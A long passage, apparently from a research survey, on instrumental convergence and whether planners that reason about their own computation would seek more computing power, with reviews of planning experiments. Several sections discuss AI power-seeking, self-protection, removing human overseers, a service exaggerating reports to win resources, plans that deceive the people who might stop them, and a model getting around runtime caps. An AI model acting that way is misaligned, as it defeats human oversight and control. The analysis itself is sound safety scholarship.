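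A third condition is a long enough horizon. An upgrade that takes an hour to install and then reduces running time by 5% saves time only if the system has more than 20 hours of work ahead of it. A planner whose utility function covers a single 16-second run has no reason to install it. Continued operation likewise has no instrumental value for a goal that the system's later actions cannot affect.

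Finally, the expected gains must exceed what the agent gives up to get them. Small gains can be enough if it gives up little. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, just like a planner that loses nothing by computing further.

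### Useful means and means worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims. The first is that power, technology or resources would be useful to a system if it had them. The second is that it would be rational to pursue them. Only the second lets us predict what the system will do, and it doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing something requires giving up other things and may fail. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not at all likely to try to get it, because the attempt would take time that Gallow values more.

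One reply is that a highly capable system could get these things with fewer downsides than a person could. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. The instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold without such assumptions.

Gallow tests the second claim by imagining an agent whose desires we know nothing about. He draws the agent's desire for each possible history of the world at random, independently of the others and from a distribution symmetric around the same average. Given any two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires in many decisions, and to make choices that allow more choices later.

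The last bias can be large. Suppose an agent can take a prize today or wait for one of four others offered on later days. If each of the five prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait with probability 4/5.

But a bias towards further choices is different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stay safe, other things being equal. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

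A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that in a long series of decisions, most agents with random goals would start by improving their technology or gathering resources, because this would give them more control later. Gallow replied that two biases pull in opposite directions. More plans may begin with such a step, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that one could design a case with neither bias, in which improved technology made each later action ten times as effective without adding any actions or uncertainty. The commenter also argued that the result about pairs of options has little bearing on the thesis when the options are whole plans, because nearly all the best plans could begin with the same step even if any two plans were equally likely to be the better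 one.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a more formal defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney defines a lottery as a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and says that one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. For example, suppose one position leads only to outcome x, and another lets the agent choose between x and y. An agent that prefers y always picks the second position, while one that prefers x finds the positions equally good and picks each half the time. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent picks the second position with probability 3/4.

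Survival usually fits this definition. A destroyed agent can affect nothing, so it has only one lottery. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and normally has others too. The definition doesn't apply to Gallow's game of Russian roulette, because an agent that plays gives up the lottery in which it is certain to be safe. Tarsney concedes that real options rarely fit the definition, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Power may therefore predict little about an agent's behaviour unless the agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control.

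Tarsney's proofs also assume that the agent is certain that its own utilities will not change and that it will keep maximizing expected utility in later choices. An agent without that certainty might have less reason to stay in operation, because its later actions might not serve its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

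Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts Gallow's distinction and adds a third claim, about how much power a system would pursue. Most people try to earn money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Arguments that AI could disempower humanity must show that systems would pursue power to that kind of extreme. Thorstad argues that it is not enough to show that power is useful, or even that systems would pursue some of it, because a system may have other goals it would not sacrifice for more power.

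## Whether a model of one's own computation leads to seeking more of it

A metareasoning planner is better placed to value computing power than any other resource an AI system might pursue. It already estimates how much its answer would improve with further computation, so that it can decide when to stop. With a little more information, it could use the same estimate to calculate the value of a faster machine.

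### What a faster machine is worth

In the earlier example, expected quality after t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/10) and each second subtracts 0.02, so net value peaks at 0.478 after 16.1 seconds. A machine twice as fast does the same work in half the time, so quality becomes 1 − exp(−t/5) and net value peaks at 0.670 after 5 ln 10, or about 11.5, seconds. The faster machine is therefore worth about 0.19 more per problem.

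The planner would finish sooner on the new machine but do more computation, because 11.5 seconds there is as much work as 23 seconds on the old one. On a machine s times as fast as the original, the best net value is

1 − (0.2/s)(1 + ln 5s)

| Speed | Best stopping time | Quality | Net value | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 s | 0.80 | 0.478 | |
| 2 | 11.5 s | 0.90 | 0.670 | 0.192 |
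| 4 | 7.5 s | 0.95 | 0.800 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 4.6 s | 0.975 | 0.883 | 0.083 |
| 16 | 2.7 s | 0.988 | 0.933 | 0.050 |

Each doubling of speed adds less utility than the one before, and even an infinitely fast machine would add only 0.52 units per problem. But a planner with many problems ahead could gain a lot in total. If getting the machine that is twice as fast loses 5 units of utility, the planner recovers them by the 27th problem.

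To calculate this, the planner needs both its performance profile and the fact that doubling the speed changes the 10 in the formula to a 5. It can then act on the figure of 0.19 only if it has an option that would obtain the machine, such as a command that rents a server.

### From managing computation to enlarging it

Omohundro's writings suggest that a system that models its own computation is close to being one that seeks more of it. In a set of lecture slides, Omohundro ranks designs for a mind by the computing resources they need. The simplest always takes the same action, which is the best strategy for an animal whose food is always to the left. Above it are designs that respond to stimuli, learn, remember episodes and deliberate. Metareasoning comes next, just below self-improvement, and full rationality is at the top. Omohundro also lists self-improvement among the things that metareasoning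 can be about, along with managing time and choosing what to train on.

However, the ranking comes from a model in which a designer picks the best system that fits within given limits on time and memory, much as in bounded optimality. It shows what a designer could build with more computation, but not that a system at one level would try to reach the next. The slides separately treat actions that increase a system's own computing resources, as an extension called "expanding minds".

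Omohundro does expect systems to move up the scale. According to *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013), a system too weak to act fully on its motivations will be driven to increase its resources until it can, while a fully rational system has no need to improve itself. The slides also give a reason to expect exceptions. They rank tasks by the time and memory that the simplest optimal agent for each would need. A system that already has enough time and memory for its task gains nothing from more. For example, an animal whose food is always to the left would not benefit from a bigger brain.

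The writer Gwern Branwen argues for a similar continuity in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only provides information, like a map program that displays the best route, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern claims that tools work better when they make more choices, and that a learning algorithm able to choose outside actions can also choose internal ones. These include how much computation to use, which part of an input to examine, which data to train on and how to design the network itself. Gwern sees no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and argues that an algorithm can do more when it can model and control more of them.

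Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can answer without acting, so it does as well as the tool when actions are useless and better when they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

Many of Gwern's examples divide up a fixed allowance. A network with "adaptive computation", for instance, runs for longer on the hard parts of a problem but stays within a given budget. It has learned what computation is worth but has no way to get more. Other examples come closer to seeking more computation. Gwern reports a proposal by Jeff Dean of Google to use learning wherever engineers now rely on rules of thumb, including decisions about which jobs should share a machine. Gwern also imagines a service whose top-level network designs other networks for customers, weighing the price of processor time against the customer's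 financial loss from errors. That system would buy more computation as long as the gain exceeded the price, and then stop, because its designers had built it to do so.

A planner that lacks the option of acquiring more computation may therefore get it from its operators. Gwern points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast, so the firm has a reason to remove the overseer. A firm whose staff must approve every server rental has a similar reason to let the program rent servers itself. This argument is about competition between firms and would apply even to a planner that represented nothing about itself.

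### How an agent could learn what better reasoning is worth

A more formal argument comes from Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which starts with an agent that has no reason to change itself at all. This agent has unlimited computing power and is separate from its environment. After each history of actions and observations, it chooses both its next action and the policy it will use from then on, so it could replace itself with any other agent. Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 states that it never will, provided that:

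1. the environment can affect the agent only through what it observes;
2. the agent has enough resources to calculate the value of every option exactly;
3. it changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent switches to another policy because that policy has a higher expected value. Then the other policy must do strictly better after some observation. But after any observation, the original agent picks the best available combination of action and future policy, including any combination the other policy would pick, so no other policy can do better.

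Real agents violate the second assumption. They can only approximate the calculation, and a larger computer would make the approximation more accurate. Hibbard concludes that an agent that models the consequences of its own resource limits will act to raise those limits.

Ordinary lookahead can't supply this model. It uses the agent's present model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, and what the agent's best action would be after that. This calculation can't represent an action making the agent's model more accurate. The agent also can't simulate its improved self. A chess program that only has time to search ten moves deep can't work out what it would play on a machine that allowed twelve, because it would have to search twelve moves deep to do so. Lookahead has the same problem with damage to the agent, so Hibbard's point also applies to self-protection.

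Hibbard's solution is for the agent to look back. For each action it has taken, it adds up the utility it obtained from then on, giving later steps less weight. If uᵢ is the utility at step i, t is the present step and γ is a discount factor below 1, the value it credits to the action at step i is

(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + γ²uᵢ₊₂ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

The division makes short and long records comparable. The agent then learns a statistical model that predicts these values from its actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. (In Hibbard's full design, utility comes from a model of human values, and a check excludes actions that merely make people easier to please.) The agent looks no further ahead than its next action and assumes nothing about what form it will have later. Hibbard calls it a self-modelling agent because it models its own calculations of value.

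In the faster-machine example, suppose the agent solves one problem per step, γ is 0.9, and the record is long. While the agent stays on the old machine, its actions have a value of about 0.478/0.1, or 4.8. An action that doubles its speed has a value of about 6.7. Once its history contains a few such upgrades, the agent can predict that another will help without simulating any of the reasoning it would make possible.

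The history has to be varied, though. An ordinary action taken just before an upgrade is also followed by high utilities, and would have a value of about 6.5, so the agent needs enough examples to tell which action raised the utilities. An agent that has always run on the same machine has no examples of upgrades, so it would have to take the relationship from other programs or extrapolate from something else it can vary, such as how long it thinks.

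Hibbard's chess example shows how such extrapolation could work. In 2013 Ferreira found an approximate relationship between the depth of a chess program's search and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Hibbard notes that this relationship can predict an improved program's strength before anyone builds it. If each extra level of depth adds 60 points and triples the search time, a machine nine times as fast could search two levels deeper in the same time and gain 120 points. The program would then score about 67% against an opponent it used to match evenly.

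This curve, like a performance profile, relates results to the amount of computation, but the planner would use it to decide how much to give up for a faster processor rather than when to stop. To do this, the planner needs to know how speed affects depth and to have an action that changes its speed. Hibbard accepts the second requirement, writing that the agent's actions must be able to express self-improvement.

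A program can even have a detailed model of itself without having a reason to seek more computing power. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own software whenever it can prove that the new version would achieve more. According to Hibbard, Schmidhuber modelled the program running on a computer but not the possibility of the computer's resources increasing. Such a machine could keep improving its code indefinitely without ever considering a second processor. Its self-model is much fuller than the chess program's, but the chess curve is more relevant to the value of hardware.

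Competition can make computation worth far more than the table of doublings suggests. Hibbard considers two programs that repeatedly play matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. A program with enough computing power to model its opponent can predict every choice and always win. In Hibbard's experiments, the programs learned with lookup tables, which grew when a program won and shrank when it lost. For a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. A small advantage can therefore determine which program ends up with all the resources, so returns don't diminish in the usual way. However, the experiments don't show a program choosing to acquire resources, because Hibbard's rules transferred them automatically. A program can also defend itself by choosing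 heads or tails at random, which wins half its games on average, however much computing power its opponent has.

### Agents that their environment computes

Hibbard's backward-looking agent learns that some actions are followed by better results, but its framework doesn't describe how the world makes an agent faster or slower. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a framework in 2012 that does, and Hibbard sets out its equations. In this framework the environment computes the agent. At each step, it produces the agent that will exist at the next step, so a history is just a sequence of agents π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The value of a history up to step t is

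v(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + v(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

The sum covers every agent the environment might produce next, ρ is the probability of each, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ₊₁ is the weight given to that step. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among all programs of length at most l, a limit that depends on the hardware available at the start.

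Additional computing power needs no special treatment in this framework. If a program's behaviour leads to a server being rented, the environment then computes more capable agents, and the utility they bring counts towards the original program's value. The limit l applies only to the original program. But finding the best program requires knowing ρ, and Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to calculate it. Orseau and Ring conceded that we know very little about ρ, since it amounts to the laws of our universe. So although the framework can represent a program acquiring more computation, it can't determine whether the best program would do so.

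Embedding also makes it harder for an agent to learn about itself. If the agent stores its history in the environment, something in the environment can alter the record. Orseau and Ring found that an agent can't always tell whether this has happened. Hibbard suggests keeping a small secure memory with codes that authenticate the rest, and notes that the agent would then have a reason to protect the secure memory. An agent that learns a model of itself from its records therefore has a reason to protect them.

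AIXI, the best-known theoretical agent, can't represent its own place in the world. It considers every environment that a very broad class of programs could generate, which takes unlimited computation. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines why AIXI has this limitation, describing it as a dualist that models itself as acting on its environment from outside, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. The obvious remedy is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations. Researchers usually assume that this fails, but the paper notes that they haven't proved it.

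*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem. If the environment contains a second AIXI agent, the first cannot represent the environment correctly, because none of the programs it considers could generate the second agent's behaviour. An agent with unlimited computation therefore can't model another agent that reasons as it does. Hibbard's agent avoids this difficulty because its history and resources are limited, so it learns only an approximate model of itself. Hibbard argues that learning such a model isn't circular.

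Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, describe an agent that is always short of computing capacity because it is a small machine that exists as a pattern within a larger computation. One example of such a computation is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its neighbours. The Game of Life can simulate any algorithm, so it could contain a learning agent, and the grid would always be larger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues define a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that keeps becoming more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's experience. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that an agent that stops learning is less interactive than it could be.

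This goal has no natural stopping point, unlike the problems described earlier that need only a finite amount of computation. More capacity helps, but only with a suitable design. In experiments, deep linear networks sustained higher interactivity as their capacity grew, while deep nonlinear networks had trouble sustaining it at all. But the agent has no way to get more capacity, because it is defined with a fixed internal memory and its learning rule only changes what that memory contains. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore study how an agent can best use the capacity it has.

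### Bounded tasks and fixed budgets

The case against a general tendency to seek computation is that most useful tasks are limited in scope and duration. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives the example of Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence it is given. A more intelligent version would have the same goal. Drexler argues that for such tasks, acquiring resources for the long term brings no benefit and wastes effort. Developers who optimize a system for such a task can therefore train it to avoid even considering irrelevant plans.

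Drexler treats supplying computing power as a separate task. One service might translate, another might allocate processors, and a third might develop better translators, each with its own limits. The translator's performance profile could be useful to the service that allocates processors, but not to the translator itself.

A planner with a short task can still have this incentive. In a summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results "using bounded resources in bounded time", and says it won't have the usual instrumental subgoals unless they help with the task before it reaches its limit. Switching to the faster machine can help in time. If the switch takes 5 seconds, the planner loses 0.1 to the delay but still has a net gain of 0.09 on a single problem. Switching is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about 9.6 seconds. If it takes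 a minute, the planner loses 1.2, and only a planner whose utility covers at least seven problems would benefit.

A time limit doesn't remove the incentive either. With 10 seconds to answer and no penalty for delay, the planner would reach a quality of 0.63 on the old machine and 0.86 on the faster one. A limit on the number of computing steps works better. If the planner may use only as many steps as the old machine performs in 10 seconds, it reaches 0.63 on both machines and gains nothing from speed unless delay matters. It would still benefit from a higher limit, so a fixed budget prevents a planner from seeking computation only if the planner can't change the budget. Omohundro's slides propose a similar restriction, that a program should use only the resources specified for it, in a list of desirable safety properties.

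The incentive is larger if the planner has a stake in later problems, as does Omohundro's chess robot, whose utility function is the sum of the ratings of all the opponents it beats. Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that training usually produces systems without such a stake. Developers adjust a system's parameters so that it does well on its tasks, and a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all.

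In that essay, Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He points out that Bostrom's thesis applies only to systems that pursue final goals, a condition many discussions omit. He allows that reinforcement learning, training on text by people who want power and resources, and economic pressure can each make systems behave in more goal-directed ways, but he argues that these are risks of particular design choices, so developers can address them. He and Hibbard could both be right, because Drexler's claim is about which systems people tend to build and Hibbard's is about what one kind of system would do.

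Drexler's proposed way of organizing AI systems also gives people control of the computing budget. Some systems draw up alternative plans, people choose among them with the help of other systems, and further systems carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources. The proposal doesn't limit how capable the systems are. A later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". On that view, people assign computing power to tasks.

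Drexler grants that the world as a whole will acquire more computing power, since competing companies each have reasons to improve their hardware and software. He calls such tendencies tropisms, by analogy with a plant growing towards light, because they arise from many local incentives without any single agent planning them. Total demand for computation could therefore grow quickly even if no individual planner sought more.

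### Plans that call for more computation

A planner that can't obtain resources for itself may still recommend that people obtain them. Stuart Armstrong has argued that this could undermine the distinction between tools and agents. If people ask a tool how best to achieve a goal with the money, energy and influence they control, the tool itself may be the most effective resource they have. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated proposal that has this as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

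Armstrong's argument requires only a search that ranks plans by their results and includes plans in which the tool itself plays a part. The tool doesn't have to want anything. Navigation software doesn't meet the second condition, because it searches only roads. A general planning system that knew about AI might meet both. Drexler calls it circular to claim that a collection of AI services would act to become an agent in order to pursue instrumental goals, since only an agent would act for that reason. This doesn't answer Armstrong, because in his argument the plan is carried out by people, who can also refuse.

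Recommending the purchase of more computing power is a milder form of seeking it. Suppose a service plans 1,000 delivery routes a month for a company and reports that a machine twice as fast would add about 192 units of value. This advice is useful, and it would be equally correct for any other program with the same performance profile.

The way the company scores the service can turn honest advice into a way of acquiring resources. Suppose the company would accept an accurate report with probability 0.5 and an exaggerated one with probability 0.8. If the service's score depends on the value the company actually obtains, the expected value is 96 units from the accurate report and 154 from the exaggerated one. Drexler's 2019 report distinguishes this from scoring advice by the results it would have if the client followed it. A service scored that way gains nothing by making acceptance more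 likely.

Wei Dai raised a harder case in the comments on Shah's summary. If someone asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer, the plan could include harmful steps, such as deceiving the people who might stop it, even though the service's task is bounded. Shah agreed and said the instrumental subgoals had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan. Shah expected them to be easier to notice and correct there, but could not fully explain why. One possible reason is that a person can read the plan. That safeguard is missing in Dai's example, where someone in a hurry to build an agent has adapted the service to write plans for a machine to execute directly. A bounded planner could therefore be part of a system that seeks computing power if it is combined with a program that carries out its plans.

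*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such combinations work in practice. Most AI agents today consist of a language model and a conventional program around it, which the paper calls the runtime. The model proposes actions in text, and the runtime carries them out. The runtime also contains the permissions, the memory and the rules for when to stop, and the model has information about these only if the runtime includes it in the model's input. In a strict version of this design, the model could predict the value of more computation very well while a few lines of ordinary code set how much it gets.

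The paper describes two ways this separation can weaken. People may come to accept a model's recommendations without checking them, so a system with no power to act still controls the outcome. And as developers train models on the results of long sequences of actions, the models learn for themselves when to stop and which tools to use. The paper predicts that control will keep moving into the model unless people deliberately resist this. The runtime can still cap processor time, but the model increasingly determines how the whole system responds to the cap, including whether the system tries to get around it.

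## Experiments with search and planning programs

Researchers have been building planners that reason about their own computation since the 1980s. Whether such a planner would seek more computing power depends partly on what it represents about its own computation, whether it learned this or its designers supplied it, who sets its compute budget, and whether any of its actions could change that budget.

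### Early programs

Horvitz's medical program Protos could forecast its own progress, but the patient's condition determined how much time it had to compute, and no treatment could speed up its computer. Russell and Wefald's Othello program relied on statistics from the game. It could only examine positions and make moves, so it couldn't speed up its computer either.

Russell and Wefald also wrote DTA*, a program for problems without an opponent, such as the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Prasangsit (1999) explains how it chooses what to examine. DTA* estimates the total cost of reaching the goal through each position at the edge of its search tree, and scores a move by the lowest estimate among the positions that follow it. The estimates are never too high, and they can only rise as the search goes deeper. Examining any move other than the current best is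 therefore pointless, because that move's estimate could only get worse. The planner will change its choice only if the best move's estimate rises above the second-best's.

Suppose the runner-up's estimate is 43, and the favourite leads to three positions with estimates of 40, 41 and 42. The planner will switch to the runner-up only if all three rise above 43. DTA* starts with the position least likely to do so, which is usually the one at 40. If that estimate doesn't rise above 43, the planner can stop without examining the other two.

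### Choosing simulations in Go

In 2012, Hay and colleagues compared a search method based on the value of computation with UCT in Go. They modified Pachi, a leading Go program at the time, to choose which possible next move to simulate based on the estimated value of running each simulation. Deeper in the search tree, the program still used UCT, and its opponent used UCT throughout.

The program had no reliable prior knowledge of how good Go moves tend to be, so it used an upper bound that holds for any distribution of results. Let x be the favourite's average result so far, y a rival's average, and n the number of times the program has simulated the rival. The value of each further simulation of the rival is then at most about

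(2(1 − x)/n) × exp(−1.37(x − y)²n)

If the favourite wins 60% of its simulated games and the rival wins 50%, the bound is about 0.002 after 100 simulations of the rival and falls below one in a million after about 530. The program stops simulating and makes a move when the bounds for all moves, including a similar one for the favourite, are below a set threshold.

The programs played 1,000 games at each setting on a small 9×9 board, using 5,000 to 15,000 simulations per move. With a threshold of one in a million, the modified program was almost always better than UCT, and it won 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move. Chance could shift that figure by about three percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the advantage. But 64% was the best result from a range of settings, and the opponent was not Pachi's strongest version.

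Part of the advantage came from stopping early, which let either program use the remaining simulations on its next move. This helped most at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to poor moves when the budget was small, and an extra simulation later helped little when it was large.

Stopping early therefore gave the program a larger budget later. But the program didn't estimate what a saved simulation would be worth. The researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with which the program won most often. They also set the allowance for each move. The program could carry forward any unused part, but it couldn't increase the allowance itself.

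Sezener and Dayan extended the approach in 2020 to choices further down the tree. In a test on an artificial tree with 128 endpoints and at most 128 simulations, their method chose better moves than UCT and three other methods when the endpoints' values were correlated, partly because only their method could exploit the correlations. Without correlations, it tied with the best of the others. They also tested two versions on peg solitaire, a puzzle in which pegs jump over and remove one another. The version that assumed no computation after the next move did best when few simulations were allowed. With many simulations, the version that assumed perfect information after that move did as well as the best alternative.

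These comparisons count simulations but not the time the program takes to choose them. Sezener and Dayan concede that their method may be worthwhile only when each simulation takes a lot of computation. Sezener's earlier thesis, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, argues that with a good planner, perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because a planner could run many roughly chosen computations in the time it takes to find the best one.

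### Planning while the world changes

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov, Kamar and Horvitz treat thinking and acting as parts of one decision process. As in Budd and colleagues' work, each state combines a state of the world with an internal state of the planner, and the world can change while the planner thinks. At every step, the planner either acts on its current plan or runs its planning algorithm a little longer.

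Solving this metalevel problem is provably at most polynomially harder than solving the original problem with the same algorithm, but polynomial growth can be steep. On a grid of 10,000 cells, a planner that passes through 1,000 internal states has a metalevel problem with 10 million states, so exact metareasoning would take much longer than solving the original problem. The proof also assumes that the planner knows in advance how its algorithm will move from one internal state to the next.

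Lin and colleagues built an approximate version around an anytime planner that keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action and lowers these limits as it runs. Suppose the limits for two actions are 50 and 52, and the last round of computation lowered them by 2 and 8. The researchers programmed it to assume that the next round will lower both limits by the same fraction of those amounts, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. The second action's limit will fall below the first's if the fraction is more than 1/3. The expected saving from another round is 1.33, so the round is worthwhile if it costs 1 but not if it costs 10. The program needs no training for this forecast because it uses its own most recent progress.

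They also defined the metareasoning gap, which measures how much metareasoning could help. It is the expected cost of following the planner's rough initial policy, divided by the expected cost with optimal metareasoning. The optimal cost is too hard to compute, so they replaced it with the cost of the best policy when computation has no cost, which gives an upper limit on the gap. They tested the program on a 100-by-100 grid with several arrangements of winds and costs.

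| Test | Cost of initial policy | Cost of best policy | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, with various costs of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Wind, with various costs of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Expensive starting cell | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Thinking lets the wind move the agent | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a helpful wind along the top row | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

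In the first two tests, the program did better than simple rules such as planning for a fixed number of rounds and then acting, even when the researchers picked the best number of rounds afterwards. It gained little when the wind could carry the agent away from the goal. The best approach there was to plan for one to three rounds and then act. But the program had to plan whenever the agent reached a cell where the program had no record of its progress, and while it planned, the wind could push the agent into another such cell.

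In the last test, a helpful wind gave the agent more chances to recover, and the program did much better even though the gap at the starting cell was smaller. That gap is therefore an imperfect guide to how much metareasoning can help. The program did worse when it looked several rounds ahead, because errors in its forecasts accumulated.

The most relevant test here starts the program in a cell where each round of thinking carries a penalty of 100, compared with 10 everywhere else. The program moved away after one round because, by its calculation, another round did not justify the penalty of 100. It calculates the value of each round as if no more thinking will follow, so the lower penalty elsewhere had no effect on its decision, although an observer might conclude that it left for that reason.

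Budd and colleagues' robot has a similar option when it leaves a radioactive area before planning, but moving doesn't make its computer any faster.

### Learning which computations to run

In 2017, Callaway and colleagues built a program that learns which computations to run. It uses their weighted sum of the myopic value, the value of perfect information and the cost, with an added term for the value of perfect information about only the part of the problem that the computation concerns. The program learns the weights by trial and error, and it learns quickly because only three of them can vary independently.

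In one test, the program chose among two to five options with unknown success rates. Its average score after deductions for computation was 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the optimal policy and 0.60 for the myopic policy. A general-purpose deep learning method scored 0.58 despite more than five times as much training. A program that always computed as much as it could scored 0.20.

In a planning test, each location in a tree of routes held a hidden reward of +1 or −1, which the planner could reveal by giving up some of its score. The learned policy achieved 98.4% of the optimal score on the trees small enough to solve exactly. Across all the trees, which had routes of up to six steps, it scored 0.392 per step, while the myopic policy scored 0.307.

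The researchers also simulated the tornado problem, on which the myopic policy fails. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado badly damages costs 20. Each city starts with a 10% chance of bad damage, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and the manager should evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5% and the expected cost to 1, so not evacuating is still no better than evacuating. A second lowers the chance to 3.3%, and not evacuating then saves 0.33. The myopic policy therefore assigns the first simulation a value of zero, although running two has an expected gain of 0.285.

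When it had 24 hours to decide about 10 or 30 cities, the learned policy made better decisions than a policy that divided simulations evenly among them. It took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, so metareasoning was worthwhile even after the researchers counted its running time.

The program learned only how to weigh its estimates. Callaway and colleagues gave it an exact model of how each computation would change its beliefs, and they list this as a limitation. They also set the penalty for computation or the time limit. The program could only choose a computation or stop.

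### Robots with a deadline

Sung and colleagues gave their 2024 robot planner a learned forecast of its own planning time. The planner starts with several outlines of a plan, such as different sequences of rooms to drive through. For each action in an outline, it uses past runs to estimate one probability distribution for how long the planner will take to work out the exact movements and another for how long the robot will take to carry them out.

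In a small example with a deadline of five time steps, a planner that works only on the most dependable outline succeeds half the time. The best policy, which succeeds 56% of the time, first spends one step on a riskier outline. If that step goes badly, the planner still has time for the dependable outline. If it goes well, the planner continues with the riskier outline and has a second way to finish it.

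The researchers' approximate method recalculates the best outline after every step, and it nearly matched a tree search on five small problems. They also tested it in a robot simulator on two larger tasks, driving through a set of offices and moving objects to a kitchen worktop.

| Method | Driving | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate after every step | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Choose the outline with the lowest average time | 0.43 | 0.48 |
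| Learn by trial and error, without forecasts | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Tree search | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Give each outline equal turns | 0 | 0 |

The figures are success rates over 100 runs, and most have a margin of error of about 0.09, so the lead over choosing the lowest average time could be due to chance. Tree search had far more time than the other methods, an average of 21 seconds for driving and 45 for moving objects, but it did worse than on the small problems because the metalevel problem had become too large for it.

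The planner represented its own running time more directly than the programs for Go or the wind grid, because it had to predict when it would finish. But it could choose only which outline to work on next, with a fixed deadline and no way to obtain a faster processor.

### DeepJEPA

More recent planners often use a world model, a neural network trained to predict the result of an action. *DeepJEPA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets such a planner decide how long to refine each prediction. On most of the paper's tasks, the planner samples 300 sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the 30 that seem to end closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

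The network updates each imagined step between one and four times. After each update, a small part of the network estimates whether another update would help. During training, this part learns from examples with known outcomes, where an update counts as helpful if it reduces the prediction error by more than 0.05%. When the planner is in use, the true outcome is unavailable, so it relies on the learned estimate.

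A smaller prediction error doesn't always lead to a better decision. Jin and colleagues proved that an update has no effect on the next round if it is too small to change which 30 sequences survive. For example, if the predicted costs of the 30th and 31st sequences differ by 0.4, and the update changes every cost by less than 0.2, the same 30 survive. The network doesn't estimate whether an update would change the planner's choice, so it learns a stand-in for the value of computation.

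| Task | Best fixed number of updates | Learned number | Average updates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 84.0% | 85.3% | 1.03 |
| One cube | 79.3% | 79.3% | 1.00 |
| Two cubes | 72.7% | 74.0% | 1.26 |
| Three cubes | 74.0% | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 10.7% | 11.6% | 1.02 |

These success rates are weak evidence that the learned rule improves planning. The largest gain, 3.3 percentage points, is five more successes in 150 attempts. Results from the three training runs varied more than this, with standard deviations between 2.5 and 8.1 points. Jin and colleagues also tried five thresholds for continuing on each task and reported the best. With three cubes, the success rates for the five thresholds average 74.3%, almost the same as the 74.0% achieved by always making a single update.

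In the block-pushing task, the network refined its prediction more than once in 1.2% of steps just before the pusher touched the block, and in 9.0% of steps at the moment of contact. It had learned when its first prediction was likely to need improvement, without being told which steps involved contact. Refining selectively may not save much time in practice, because the computer processes many steps together and a few that need another update can hold up the rest.

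### What the planners could do about their budgets

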